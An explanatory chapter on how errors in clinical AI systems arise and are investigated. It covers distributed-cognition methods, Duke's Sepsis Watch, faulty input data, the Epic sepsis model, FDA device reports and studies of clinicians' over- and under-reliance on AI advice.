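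By the ninth week, the diagrams had gradually become useful. He used them to prepare questions the evening before each visit, and he learned a lot from a few hours in the theatre. One of his earlier diagrams, from the Contextual Inquiry stage, pointed to a risk at informal shift changes. Two anaesthetists normally shared each patient and briefed each other when one came back, but in rare cases both left at once, and information could get lost.

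DiCoT's two creators supervised the study's only learner, so a beginner without their help might have done worse. The study also can't show whether a second beginner in the same theatre would have found the same risks. This matters when using the method as evidence about a failure, because findings that depend on the observer are hard to act on.

DiCoT is meant for teamwork in general. Furniss and colleagues also describe a related method, Determining Information flow Breakdown, that other researchers designed for harmful events in hospitals. The analyst gathers data, models the system and then works through a checklist of ways the flow of information can fail. This method may be more direct than DiCoT for an investigation that begins with a patient already in intensive care.

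### What the observer has to collect

Watching people shows what they do but not what they are thinking, and an interview a week later relies on memory, so most studies combine the two. The analyst also needs copies or photographs of the artefacts, because they hold much of the information. Electronic logs can supply exact times, and Wilson and colleagues suggest tracing the path of information by when staff enter and open records. On the invented ward, a log would show when the assistant typed the reading but not when she counted the breaths, so the analyst would miss the delay without an observer or the folded sheet.

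Two recent papers by Milisa Manojlovich's team explain how to record a doctor's side of the work on video. In *Using Video Ethnography and Stimulated Recall Interviews to Describe the Diagnostic Process*, Manojlovich, Cassady and colleagues (2025) had 11 senior emergency doctors each wear a small head-mounted camera for about two hours. The researchers picked short clips that showed the doctor's workflow, use of artefacts or conversations with others. They later played the clips to the doctor and asked what he or she had been thinking, a technique called stimulated recall.

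The doctors described several routes information took outside the official record. For urgent tests such as blood gases, a paper printout sometimes reached them faster than the electronic result. Some wrote out every diagnosis they were considering, partly so that later staff would know what the first doctor had worried about. In distributed-cognition terms, this turned a private thought into a representation that someone else could check.

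*Using "Own-Point-of-View" Video and Stimulated Recall to Reveal Physician Thought Processes* (Manojlovich, Cassady and colleagues, 2026) gives the practical details. The camera cost only $188, but the project needed a lot of staff time. Two researchers accompanied each doctor and spent two and a half to six hours on site to get about two hours of film. One of them went ahead to ask each patient for permission, and 54 of 69 agreed. The emergency department was so noisy that the team added a second audio recorder after the fifth session.

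The team also left out critically ill patients, understandably, although a failure in their care would matter most. Only doctors had cameras on them. The theory is that thinking is spread across a whole team, so a nurse should probably have had a camera too, especially where nurses receive the alerts. Neither paper involved an AI model, but a researcher could use the same technique with a nurse and a risk score, and play back the moment when she looked at the screen and decided whether to phone.

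This approach is slow. Hutchins recommends that investigators learn the trade they are studying, which the textbook says can take months or years. A quicker option is to spend a few weeks with one team. The textbook's author spent six weeks with a group of engineers before analysing why new networking technology was causing them long delays. Furniss and colleagues needed about 150 hours on the cancer ward to study one glucose meter. The textbook concludes that such detailed analysis is unlikely to be practical for ordinary commercial projects but can be valuable in large or safety-critical ones. If the system includes AI, the supplier may also replace the model before the analyst has finished. Much of the trace would probably still hold, because the trolley would still be in the same place, but the analyst would have to check how staff responded to the new scores.

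### Sepsis Watch at Duke University

Sepsis is an abnormal reaction to infection that can lead to organ failure and death. *The Human Body is a Black Box* (Sendak, Futoma and colleagues, 2019) reports that about one in five patients admitted to Duke University's hospital develop it, and that about one in ten of those die during their stay. Doctors have no single standard for diagnosing sepsis, and experts who review the same case often disagree. So when a doctor hears that a patient is at high risk, no single test result can confirm or rule out sepsis.

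In 2016, a group of doctors at Duke proposed a project to detect and treat sepsis better. The project led to Sepsis Watch, which the emergency department began using in November 2018, according to Experientia's *How an AI tool for fighting hospital deaths actually worked*. Sepsis Watch includes a deep learning model, which learns patterns from large amounts of data through many layers of calculation. A nurse monitors the model's predictions on an iPad. If a patient seems to have sepsis or to be at high risk of it, the nurse phones the emergency doctor responsible for that patient.

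The table traces the information from the record to the treatment. Its first two columns follow Sendak and colleagues' overview of the system. The other two are reconstructed from how records, screens and phone calls generally work, so an observer at Duke would have to check them.

| Form of the information (reported) | Who or what produces it (reported) | What it may lose, add or delay (reconstructed) | Who could notice an error (reconstructed) |
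|---|---|---|---|
| Data in the electronic record | Duke's record system | Leaves out whatever nobody has entered yet | Staff at the bedside, who can see the patient |
| Prediction of sepsis risk | The deep learning model | Merges many readings into one result, without the reasons | Nobody, from the prediction alone |
| Patient card on the iPad | The Sepsis Watch app | Waits until the nurse next looks | The nurse, if she also opens the record |
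| Risk category, spoken on the phone | The nurse | Drops most of the detail; gains her timing, tone and anything she adds | The doctor, by asking questions or examining the patient |
| Decision on treatment | The emergency doctor | Adds the doctor's own findings; may come late on a busy shift | The nurse, if the decision does not fit what she knows |
| Progress of treatment on the iPad | The nurse | May leave out patients whom the doctor chose not to treat | The nurse, who can see that a step is unfinished |

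In this overview, the nurse has a modest part in the decision. She checks a screen, passes on a category and follows the treatment if the doctor agrees. Sendak and colleagues say the overview covers only the most basic aspects. A second study describes a much larger job for the nurse, so the sixth step of the procedure, which compares the official account with the work as people do it, is very important here.

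Elish and Watkins, in *Repairing Innovation* (2020), found that Duke's rapid response nurses, who normally attend patients who suddenly get worse, did most of the work of fitting the tool into the hospital. Elish and Watkins call this "repair work". A new tool breaks existing arrangements, such as who tells whom about a patient, and somebody has to mend them before the tool can be useful. They add that this work is often hidden and undervalued.

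One of the arrangements the tool disrupted was the hierarchy between doctors and nurses, PS News (2023) reports. Nurses were now phoning doctors about the doctors' own patients because of a prediction the doctors had not asked for. The press article *AI Can Help Patients—but Only If Doctors Understand It* reports that some doctors responded with indifference or suspicion. Dina Sarro, one of the nurses, recalled doctors asking her why the software had picked out a particular patient. She had no good answer, "because it's based on an algorithm".

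The nurses developed new ways of working that made the warnings more acceptable to doctors. Data & Society's *Disruption and Repair* mentions that they drew on their knowledge of the team's schedules. This would help a nurse judge when a doctor could take in a warning and when a call would just interrupt. The model's output included none of this knowledge. The nurses were adding to the message in the table's fourth row, and their additions seem to have been part of why doctors acted on it.

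So a large part of the task took place between the iPad and the doctor's decision. Even a correct prediction could achieve nothing if the nurse's call went badly. A developer at another hospital might copy the model but replace the call with an automatic message, because the overview makes the call look like simple relaying. A nurse can choose when to call and respond to a sceptical doctor, which the message could not do. It is unclear whether fewer patients would then get treatment, but the nurses' experience at Duke is a good reason to test this before removing the call.

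### Did the doctors need an explanation?

Sendak and colleagues gave low priority to making the model explain its predictions, an obvious fix for Sarro's difficulty. They argue that doctors already rely on laboratory results without knowing in detail how the tests work, and that much of what happens in the human body is unexplained. They tried to earn doctors' trust in other ways, such as thorough documentation and tests of the model on Duke's own patients.

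The comparison with laboratory tests is partly persuasive. Doctors trust those tests partly because regulators make sure they are reliable, and because doctors know how often a given test is wrong. A nurse who phones through a blood result does not have to defend the way the test works. Sepsis Watch was new and had not yet earned that trust from the doctors who received the calls, so the nurses had to build some of it themselves. An accurate explanation on the patient card, short enough to read out, might have helped Sarro. But a reputation for being right could have helped as much without an explanation, and perhaps more reliably.

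### How far the Duke evidence goes

The evidence is mostly qualitative. An anthropologist carried out 27 interviews and more than thirty hours of observation for the work Sendak and colleagues describe. She had independent funding, but most of her co-authors had built the tool. Madeleine Clare Elish is an author of both studies, so their agreement is weaker support than agreement between two separate teams would be. Neither study was designed to list representations as Hutchins did. Both describe a sociotechnical system, and the table applies his method to part of what they report.

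Interviews and observation can show that nurses did this work and that the doctors' response depended on it. But finding what share of the treated patients would have gone untreated without it takes numerical attribution, which requires comparing results with and without a given part of the system.

### Are a nurse and an iPad the same kind of thing?

The table puts the nurse and the app in the same column because both turn one representation into another. A long-standing objection to distributed cognition is that it treats people and things alike. Unlike an iPad, a nurse is responsible for the patient and can be upset by a doctor's rudeness. A nurse may put off a call because the last one went badly, and no list of representations would predict that.

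Hutchins partly answers this objection by describing the pilots' thinking separately, and he says that knowing about the people still matters. When the investigator only wants to find where a figure changed, it also helps to treat a person and a screen alike at first, because this avoids assuming that the person must be the weak point. The objection is stronger when the investigator wants to know why something happened. Elish and Watkins found the undervalued work at Duke because they paid attention to status and to who got credit, which the six steps leave out. The social-structure model in DiCoT covers some of this, but Berndt and colleagues say that it is less developed than the models of information flow, layout and artefacts. An analyst who uses the method on an AI system should therefore also ask people what burden a phone call or a refusal places on them.

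### What 37 hospital studies found

Wilson and colleagues looked for every study that used distributed cognition to examine decisions in acute care, which includes emergency departments, operating theatres and intensive care. For this scoping review (a survey of the existing research on a subject), they searched eight databases up to September 2020 and screened 3,213 articles, of which 37 qualified. Eighteen of the 37 studies took place in intensive care units.

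Thirty of the 37 studies were qualitative, and the other seven mixed qualitative and quantitative methods. Researchers observed staff in 35 of them. The studies mostly examined how information flowed and how people coordinated their tasks, and only three considered the horizon of observation. The artefacts studied included records, whiteboards, infusion pumps and pagers, but no predictive model, so we can't tell from this review how well the approach works with AI.

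Some of the studies did find specific weaknesses. In one hospital, doctors received no notification when a scan was ready, so they had to keep checking the system. Several studies traced errors to interruptions, or to information that staff lost when patients arrived, left or moved between teams. Outside acute care, Furniss and colleagues cite a study of medication errors in homes for older people. Its researchers came to focus on the documents, procedures and channels through which drug information passed, rather than blaming individual carers.

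Wilson and colleagues also use the example of a pregnancy test to show what a trace adds to an ordinary case review. Someone reviewing the doctor's decision might conclude that the test result was critical to the case. A distributed-cognition analysis could find where and when the result was available, and why it never reached the doctor. A hospital can act on the second finding, for example by changing where the result appears.

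But the review found little evidence on how errors arise, and even less on how to prevent them. Most of the studies recorded events an observer could see, such as a conversation or an entry on a whiteboard. They rarely followed a decision as it developed across a team, or linked it to what happened to the patient. The reviewers also rated how well each study's results supported its conclusions, and gave 21 of the 37 studies three out of five, meaning the conclusions were probably justified.

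The common criticism that distributed cognition describes work without measuring it therefore seems right about the research so far. It is less convincing about the method, because a good description gives researchers something specific to measure. Wilson and colleagues suggest comparing hospitals that organise the same work differently, or using an ABA design, in which researchers measure the work, change one thing, measure again and then change it back. On the invented ward, a manager could put a second computer trolley next to the patients for a month and then take it away. If late and mistyped readings fell that month and rose again afterwards, the hospital would have good evidence that the trolley's position was contributing to the errors.

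## Errors that enter before the model runs

On the invented ward, the electronic record already held the wrong breathing rate when the software read it. The software had no other source for that rate, so a mistyped 14 and a true 14 would produce the same score.

Tests on stored data tend to hide such errors because testers clean the data first. They often drop patients with missing values, convert units and throw out blurred images. They may also use the final value in the record, including corrections made the next day. The score then shows how well the model works on data without many of the faults found on a ward.

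### Five kinds of unsound input

| Fault | Example | What a test on cleaned data would show | What would reveal the fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor capture | A blurred photograph or a loose sensor | Good accuracy, because testers removed the bad images | A count of unreadable inputs at each site |
| Late or missing entry | A blood result that arrives after the first scores | Good accuracy, because the stored record is complete | The times of measurement, entry and prediction, side by side |
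| Outdated record | A list of drugs the patient no longer takes | Good accuracy, if the answer key is equally old | A check of some entries against the patient |
| Wrong identity or units | Another patient's blood sample, or pounds typed as kilograms | Good accuracy, because testers corrected or dropped the mismatches | Repeat identity checks, and alarms for sudden changes |
| Input that contains a professional's suspicion | An order for antibiotics | Very good accuracy, because the order predicts the diagnosis | A separate score for predictions made before the doctor acted |

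Simple automatic checks catch some of these faults. A blood glucose of 5.5 is normal in the units British hospitals use but would be dangerously low in American units, so a range check would probably stop it. A weight of 154 pounds entered in a kilogram field is harder to catch because 154 kilograms is believable for a large adult, and a drug dose based on it would be 2.2 times the correct dose. If a laboratory puts one patient's name on another's blood sample, a range check is unlikely to help because every value is genuine.

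Even a careful test can miss an outdated record. If the testers take their answer key from the same database that the model reads, the test will mark the model correct for repeating the outdated information.

University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) describes a different problem, caused by late entries. Some data that would help a model identify sepsis very accurately may reach the record too late for doctors to treat the patient any earlier. A test that ignores the time of each entry will still give the model full credit for predictions based on that data.

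### Eye screening in Thai clinics

Diabetes can damage the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye, and early treatment can save a patient's sight. Google developed a deep learning system to detect this damage in photographs. Beede, Baylor and colleagues studied its use in 11 clinics in Thailand, where nurses took the photographs (*A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics for the Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy*, 2020).

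The developers had set the system to reject poor photographs because a wrong grade could do harm. In the first six months, it rejected 393 of 1,838 images, or about 21%. A good photograph of the retina needs a dark room, where the pupil widens, but many of the clinics could not darken their rooms. A patient with a rejected photograph had to see a specialist elsewhere, which could mean a long trip and a day off work. Nurses were frustrated when the system rejected photographs they thought were readable.

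A test using only photographs of acceptable quality would miss that fifth of the images. Rejecting them was still safer than what the ward software did, because the nurse knew at once that something was wrong. But the rejections burdened patients. A clinic could get fewer rejections by darkening the room, while a developer could have the system accept slightly worse photographs. The developer would first need to know how many more wrong grades that would cause.

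### What safety reports contain

Manufacturers, hospitals and others report deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions involving medical devices to MAUDE, a public database run by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). An early systematic analysis of machine learning devices in MAUDE covers 266 reports on 25 devices, from January 2015 to October 2021. Two investigators classified each report separately and then agreed on its main cause.

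| Main cause | Reports | Share of 266 |
|---|---|---|
| The device failed to capture any data | 203 | 76% |
| The device captured faulty data | 15 | 6% |
| The algorithm produced a wrong or inaccurate result | 25 | 9% |
| Other faults in the software or its display | 4 | 2% |
| The user chose wrong settings, calibration or positioning | 11 | 4% |
| The user relied on the device for something outside its purpose | 7 | 3% |

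(The published categories add up to 265.) The top two rows together give the headline finding that 82% of the reports, or 218, involved data input. Most of the 203 failures to capture data were mechanical, such as broken parts, overheating, and scanner arms that moved without a command. If a scanner stops before it takes a picture, the model has no image to misread, so 218 is not the number of models that bad data misled. One mammography device accounted for 184 of the 266 reports.

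The reports most like the ward's typing error are the 15 with faulty data and the 11 in which the user set something up wrongly. These total 26, about the same as the 25 algorithm errors. These counts are more relevant than the 82% to whether a wrong result began in the model or in its input.

Some of the 26 were serious. In one case, the user of a heart ultrasound machine had replaced the manufacturer's settings, so the scan did not show a leaking valve. Treatment was delayed and the patient died, though nobody could establish how much difference the delay made. In another, a radiotherapy planner working from home on a small laptop moved the target area with an accidental click. A colleague reviewed and approved the plan without noticing, and the patient received a dose in the wrong place. The classification allows only one main cause, so the second case counts as a user's mistake, although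 the small screen, the easily triggered function and the failed review all contributed.

User mistakes led to only 18 of the 266 reports (7%), but 10 of those described harm to a patient, compared with 33 of the 248 reports on device problems. Harm was therefore 4.2 times as likely in reports of user mistakes (95% confidence interval 2.5 to 7). The true ratio may be lower, because manufacturers must report a malfunction that could seriously injure someone even if it hurts nobody, while the people who file reports may never hear about a user's harmless mistake. Manufacturers also filed 241 of the reports, and some of them wrote that the device had worked as designed and that the user was at fault, which may have been true but was also clearly in their interest to conclude.

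### Can anyone tell from a report whether AI was involved?

Reports on AI devices often contain too little information to decide whether AI was involved in a safety problem. Handley, Krevat and colleagues (2024) read 429 such reports for the *npj Digital Medicine* article *Artificial intelligence related safety issues associated with FDA medical device reports*. They judged that AI was potentially involved in 108 of them (25%) and could not decide for another 148 (34%).

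*A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) analysed 943 reports from 2010 to 2023. None recorded where the event happened, and 73% did not state whether the person reporting it was a health professional. Two reports were filed as deaths, but neither contained any sign that the device had caused the death. In another report, a patient had serious chest pain after a heart analysis wrongly found nothing, and the manufacturer traced the error to a human analyst, not the software.

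The totals also depend on what counts as an AI device. A blood glucose monitor accounted for 275 of the 943 reports. The earlier analysis of 266 reports excluded glucose meters because the investigators found no evidence that the meters used machine learning.

Even complete reports would miss some faults. Babic and colleagues give the example of a device that tells each of 100 patients that they have an 80% chance of a disease, when only 30 of them have it. No single patient's result proves that the device is faulty, since some patients with an 80% chance of a disease won't have it. The fault appears only when someone compares all 100 predictions with the diagnoses. Doctors may also ignore a useless product without reporting it. This makes it hard to interpret the low rate in *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices*, which found reported adverse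 events for 5.2% of cleared devices.

Recalls give a somewhat firmer signal, because a manufacturer has to act. In *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found that manufacturers had recalled 43 of 903 devices by August 2024: 12 of the 31 with a reported usage problem (39%) and 31 of the other 872 (4%). After adjusting for other device features, the researchers estimated that devices with a usage problem were 3.33 times as likely to be recalled at any given time. The 95% credible interval runs from 0.97 to 10.71, so the true effect could be anything from none to very large.

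Part of that link may be circular. Some of the usage problems came from manufacturers' notices about corrective action, which manufacturers may publish because of a recall. Ren and colleagues found clearer evidence that devices combining software with hardware are more likely to be recalled than software alone (12.1% against 2.1%), which fits the many mechanical failures in the earlier reports. In a separate count of 60 recalled devices, reported by MedTech Dive, the most common cause was diagnostic or measurement errors, which could come from a bad sensor as well as a bad algorithm.

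All these figures are out of date. The FDA has now authorised at least 1,357 devices that use AI, twice as many as it had by the end of 2022, according to Reuters' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries*. The 266 reports only go up to 2021, so they are a poor guide to the faults of current devices.

### The Epic sepsis model

Researchers have independently tested Epic's sepsis prediction model several times, but people still disagree about where its errors came from. In a 2021 study at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's medical centre, the model missed 67% of sepsis cases. The researchers examined the records of 27,697 patients, according to NHLBI, the US heart, lung and blood institute. They measured an AUC (area under the curve) of 0.63, well below the 0.76 to 0.83 in Epic's own documents, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis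 prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*. The AUC is the chance that the model scores a random patient with sepsis above a random patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

Epic and the University of Michigan researchers had measured different things. In the university's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers said that Epic's analysis was not wrong but defined sepsis by billing codes, which he considered imprecise. The Michigan team also disagreed with Epic about when sepsis begins. The start time affects the result a lot, because a prediction only helps if it comes before doctors have made the diagnosis themselves.

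*Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) tested this on 77,582 hospital stays at Michigan, using each patient's highest score up to each of three cut-off times. The earliest cut-off was the first order for antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test, taken as a sign that doctors suspected sepsis.

| Scores included | AUC | Sepsis cases flagged | Flags that were correct |
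|---|---|---|---|
| All scores until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Scores before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Scores before doctors showed any suspicion | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

In about 85% of the sepsis cases, doctors had ordered at least one of these tests or treatments before the patient met the criteria. Epic's model used antibiotics as one of its inputs, so when a doctor suspected sepsis and ordered them, the score could rise and trigger an alert for sepsis the doctor already suspected. More careful record-keeping would not fix this, since the order was already recorded accurately. Researchers call the problem label leakage, because information about the answer has leaked into the input.

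Leakage probably explains only part of the drop, though. Kamran and colleagues built a simple comparison model that ignored doctors' orders and used vital signs, nursing scores, age and similar data. Its AUC also fell between the two earlier cut-offs, from 0.60 to 0.51, while Epic's fell from 0.62 to 0.47. So even the model without the orders did little better than chance before doctors acted. An earlier cut-off leaves less information about the patient and fewer scores from which to take the highest. Leakage might explain the extra fall in Epic's AUC.

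Epic disputed the wider conclusion. A spokesperson told Becker's Hospital Review (*Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds*) that other organisations had used the same model in different workflows and published positive effects on patients. That is possible, since an alert might prompt a busy team to act on a suspicion it already has. But the benefit would then come from reminding doctors, rather than from detecting sepsis before they do.

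### Were poor records to blame?

In the opinion article *When AI Fails, What Actually Failed?*, Santoro (2026) blames the 2021 result on the hospital's records. He writes that staff entered laboratory values and vital signs late or in fields the model could not read, and that a clinician using the same record would have had the same bad information. He does not measure how often this happened. The clinician could also have looked at the patient, and so would have relied on the record less than the model did.

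There are other possible explanations for the poor result. Michigan Medicine's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a study of nine hospitals in which the model did worse where more patients had sepsis, cancer or several illnesses at once. Sepsis may be harder to tell apart from other problems in very sick patients, even when staff fill in the record carefully.

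The best evidence against Santoro's explanation comes from the second version of Epic's model, released in 2022. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey et al., 2026) compared both versions on the same patients in four US health systems. The old version's AUC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84 across sites, and the new version's from 0.82 to 0.92. Both versions used the same hospitals' records, so a large part of the old version's weakness must have been in the model. When the researchers counted only scores from before doctors showed any suspicion of sepsis, the new version's AUC fell by just 0.01 to 0.03.

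This comparison has two weaknesses. Engineers tuned the new version to each hospital's past data, so it may have learned that hospital's record-keeping habits. Record-keeping could therefore still have contributed to the old version's problems. The new version also triggered real alerts, whereas the old one ran silently. If its alerts led doctors to order cultures and antibiotics, more of its flagged patients would have met the study's definition of sepsis, which required both. Wong and colleagues acknowledge this risk but found that the hospitals' sepsis rates had not changed, so the effect was probably small.

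Late data was still a problem for the new version. Epic advises hospitals to ignore its scores in the first hour if no complete blood count, a common laboratory test, is available. The researchers therefore excluded patients who met the sepsis criteria in that hour with no blood count available. These patients made up 9.8% of sepsis cases at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta and 30.1% at Michigan. The researchers set the alert threshold to catch 60% of the remaining cases. If the excluded patients count as missed, the share caught at Michigan falls to about 42% (0.699 × 0.60). Some of them may have arrived so obviously ill that they needed no alert, but a hospital deciding whether to speed up its blood tests would want both figures.

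Patients may also meet the criteria later than doctors would want to start treatment. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment* asked 153 clinicians when they would start antibiotics in cases based on eight real patients. On average, they would have started 7.0 hours before the patient met Sepsis-3, a standard definition that the new Epic model was trained to predict. At two of the four health systems in the 2026 test, the typical correct alert came less than five hours before that point. Eight cases are too few for a reliable average, but they suggest a model can predict its target well and still alert doctors later than they would want.

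The old model's problems seem to have come mainly from its developers' choice of inputs and from the difficulty of spotting sepsis early. Poor records may have made them worse, but nobody has shown by how much. Having nurses enter data faster would probably not have helped much on its own.

### The strike on a school in Minab

In February 2026, 165 people died when a US Tomahawk missile hit Shajareh Tayyebeh, a girls' school in the Iranian city of Minab. Most of the dead were girls between 7 and 12 years old. Santoro reports that a preliminary military investigation attributed the strike to outdated targeting data in a US Defense Intelligence Agency database. The database listed the school as a military facility, an error that was at least a decade old.

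If that finding holds, the error began when the use of the site changed and nobody updated the entry. The wrong entry was then a latent condition for years, until somebody used it to choose a target. The investigation is preliminary and may still find other causes.

Claims about AI go further than this finding. Santoro describes commentators who question whether AI should have any weight in lethal targeting and who fear that it corrupts the judgement of its supervisors. Others blame the procedures for verifying intelligence, which would matter with or without AI. Santoro treats Minab as a failure of information. He argues that a person consulting the database would have reached the same conclusion, and writes that "the system processed it faithfully". That wording assumes an AI system handled the target, but a finding that the database was out of date does not establish this.

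His argument about the human operator is convincing only if the operator looked at nothing except the database. He also reports that the school had long been clearly separate from the neighbouring military compound, that the compound's security posts had been gone for years, and that the school was the only working facility on the site. An analyst who compared the entry with recent satellite images might well have noticed the error. Like comparing the speed card with the cockpit's weight display, this would have checked the record against another source, which a second person reading the same database could not do.

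AI could therefore have contributed without misreading any data, if people skipped or shortened such a comparison because they relied on its output. It could also have played no part. To find out, investigators would need to know which software, if any, handled the target, what it displayed, and what the people approving the strike checked. How much of this they can learn depends on what was logged. Until they publish those findings, there is little support for claiming either that AI caused the strike or that it made no difference. The database needs correcting in either case, because a person or program that relies on it alone could make the same mistake about another building.

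## Errors that arise when a person uses the output

A low risk score affects a patient only when somebody acts on it. On the invented ward, what happened to the patient that night depended partly on what the nurse and the doctor did with the score, and this would have been true even if the model had been at fault.

People can misuse AI output in two opposite ways. Over-reliance means accepting output they should have rejected, as the doctor arguably did. Researchers often call this "automation bias", an effect that *Augmentation or erosion?* traces to research on aviation. Under-reliance means rejecting output they should have accepted, as a nurse might do with a correct alert after a run of false ones.

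Before calling an error over-reliance, an investigator should establish what the person could have checked at the time, because in hindsight everyone who accepted a wrong score seems to have relied on it too much. The doctor, for example, was on the phone and couldn't see the patient. If a tool is right nine times out of ten and the user has no means or no time to check it, accepting its advice is reasonable, even though the user will be wrong one time in ten.

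### How a better model can lead to worse decisions

Suppose a model is right in a share p of cases, and a person makes the final decision. The person decides correctly in a share a of the cases where the model is right, and in a share b of the cases where it is wrong. The accuracy of the two together is

p × a + (1 − p) × b

Under-reliance lowers a, and over-reliance lowers b.

In an invented example, a hospital's model is right in 90% of cases (p = 0.90). Staff decide correctly in 95% of the cases where the model is right (a = 0.95) and 40% of those where it is wrong (b = 0.40), so they decide correctly in 89.5% of all cases. The hospital then buys a better model, which is right in 93% of cases. Staff trust it more and check it less, so they decide correctly in only 10% of the cases where it is wrong (b = 0.10). With a unchanged, their overall accuracy falls to 89.05%.

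| Per 10,000 cases (invented) | Old model | Better model |
|---|---|---|
| Model wrong | 1,000 | 700 |
| Model wrong, staff catch it | 400 | 70 |
| Model wrong, staff miss it | 600 | 630 |
| Model right, staff overrule it | 450 | 465 |
| Wrong decisions in total | 1,050 | 1,095 |

The better model makes 300 fewer errors, but more of its errors get past the staff. The upgrade would improve decisions only if staff still caught more than about 16% of the new model's errors. They could fall short of that even if nobody became careless, because a better model probably stops making the most obvious errors first, and the remaining ones may be harder to spot.

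With either model, the staff also do slightly worse than the model would alone, because they wrongly overrule it more often than they catch its errors. That is not enough reason to remove them, because the formula counts every error equally, while on a ward an unnecessary visit from the doctor is much less harmful than a missed emergency.

### What happened with 46 doctors

*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) provides enough detail to fill in the formula with real numbers. In the study, 46 doctors working in dermatology each answered 16 multiple-choice questions, first alone. They then saw the answer from CORA, a system that retrieves and cites passages from guidelines and a textbook, and could change their own. The table is calculated from the published counts.

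| | Decisions | Doctors right before seeing CORA's answer | Doctors right afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| CORA right | 644 | 73.4% | 89.6% |
| CORA wrong | 92 | 52.2% | 33.7% |
| All | 736 | 70.8% | 82.6% |

Here p is 0.875, a is 0.896 and b is 0.337. The doctors' average accuracy rose by about 12 percentage points, but it fell by more than 18 points in the cases where CORA was wrong.

Under-reliance was the more common problem. Doctors kept a wrong answer 61 times when CORA had the right one, and they gave up a right answer 17 times when CORA was wrong. A manager who read only about the 17 cases might tell the doctors to be more sceptical of CORA, which could easily lead them to reject more of its right answers. CORA alone would have scored 87.5%, better than the doctors did with its help.

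The study had no group that reconsidered its answers without AI, so some of the improvement may have come from having a second try. The questions were also written exercises, with no patient to examine.

### Joint Activity Testing

Joint Activity Testing is a method for measuring how people perform with an AI tool when the tool is good, mediocre and bad. Dane Morey, Michael Rayo and David Woods of Ohio State University began developing it in 2020. Woods, an engineering psychologist, had proposed in 1985 that designers judge a person and a machine by their joint performance. In the team's largest test, participants judged whether a patient was heading for an emergency, a decision much like the one on the invented ward. The team published the test in June 2025, according to Ohio State University's *Setting New Standards for Human–AI Teaming in Safety-Critical Settings* (2025).

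The testers first choose cases of varying difficulty, including some that the AI gets badly wrong. The nursing study used ten historical intensive-care patients. The testers then decide which versions of the tool to compare. In the nursing study, everyone saw the patient's vital signs and laboratory results. Depending on the condition, they saw these alone, with a predicted percentage risk of an emergency, with AI annotations that highlighted relevant data, or with both.

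Next, people do the task. In the study, 450 nursing students (mostly undergraduates) and 12 licensed nurses rated their concern for each patient on a scale up to 10. Performing well meant reporting high concern for the emergency patients and low concern for the others.

Finally, the testers plot people's performance against the difficulty of the cases. In the nursing study, the main difficulty was how misleading the AI was. Morey and Rayo's *Joint Activity Testing (JAT)*, from Ohio State University, calls the result a joint performance graph, and describes a system as brittle if its performance collapses in critical situations. A gentle slope would suggest that people can cope as the AI gets worse. Morey and Rayo say they designed the method so that testers could extrapolate to situations they had not tested.

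*How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (AI Frontiers, 2025) reports that participants performed 53% to 67% better with AI predictions than without them when the predictions were most correct. When the predictions were most misleading, participants performed 96% to 120% worse.

Performance could fall by more than 100% because the team measured it by how well participants told emergencies from non-emergencies. Suppose that without AI, their average concern was 7 for emergency patients and 4 for the others. Losing that three-point gap entirely would be a 100% loss. A larger loss would mean that they worried more about the stable patients than about the ones in danger.

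Participants followed a wrong prediction even when the highlighted data did not support it. Adding annotations to the prediction made no significant difference, and annotations alone affected participants in a similar way to the prediction, but less strongly. The screen showed the prediction as a solid red bar, which Rayo said "swept everything else away" (Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025)).

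The algorithm struggled with some cases that the participating nurses found easy without AI. In those cases, its misleading predictions led the nurses to misjudge patients they would otherwise have judged correctly. Separate tests of the nurses and the algorithm would have suggested that each could make up for the other's weaknesses, so a designer might have expected the nurses to catch these errors.

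An average can hide this problem. Suppose the AI is very accurate for nine patients in ten and improves staff performance on them by 60%, but misleads staff about the tenth and worsens their performance by 110%. On average, performance improves by 43% (0.9 × 60 − 0.1 × 110). A hospital that saw only the average would probably buy the tool, without learning that among a tenth of its patients, staff could no longer tell who was in danger.

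The main weakness of the study is that it covers only ten patients. With 462 participants, the results for those patients are fairly precise, but ten patients are a small sample of what happens in intensive care, and recruiting more nurses would not change that. Extrapolating from the graph also assumes that the trend continues beyond the tested cases. The team acknowledges that the method is slower, more expensive and more dependent on expertise than automated tests of an algorithm.

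### Planting wrong advice on purpose

A good model makes few errors, so researchers who rely on the errors it happens to make learn little about how people respond to them. Chanda and colleagues had only 48 decisions in which a doctor began with the right answer and CORA was wrong. Some researchers therefore plant errors in the advice.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial of 44 doctors in Pakistan in 2025. All had taken a 20-hour AI course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could choose to consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. One group received the recommendations unchanged, while the other received versions with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. The first group scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning and the second 73.3%, a difference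 of 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment.

If the whole loss came from the three cases with errors, it was about 28 points per case. Only about 70% of the doctors consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, so the effect on those who did was probably larger. Every doctor had taken the course, so the trial shows that doctors can still be misled after taking it, but not whether it helped. The trial also had no group without AI, so we don't know whether doctors with half-wrong advice did worse than they would have alone.

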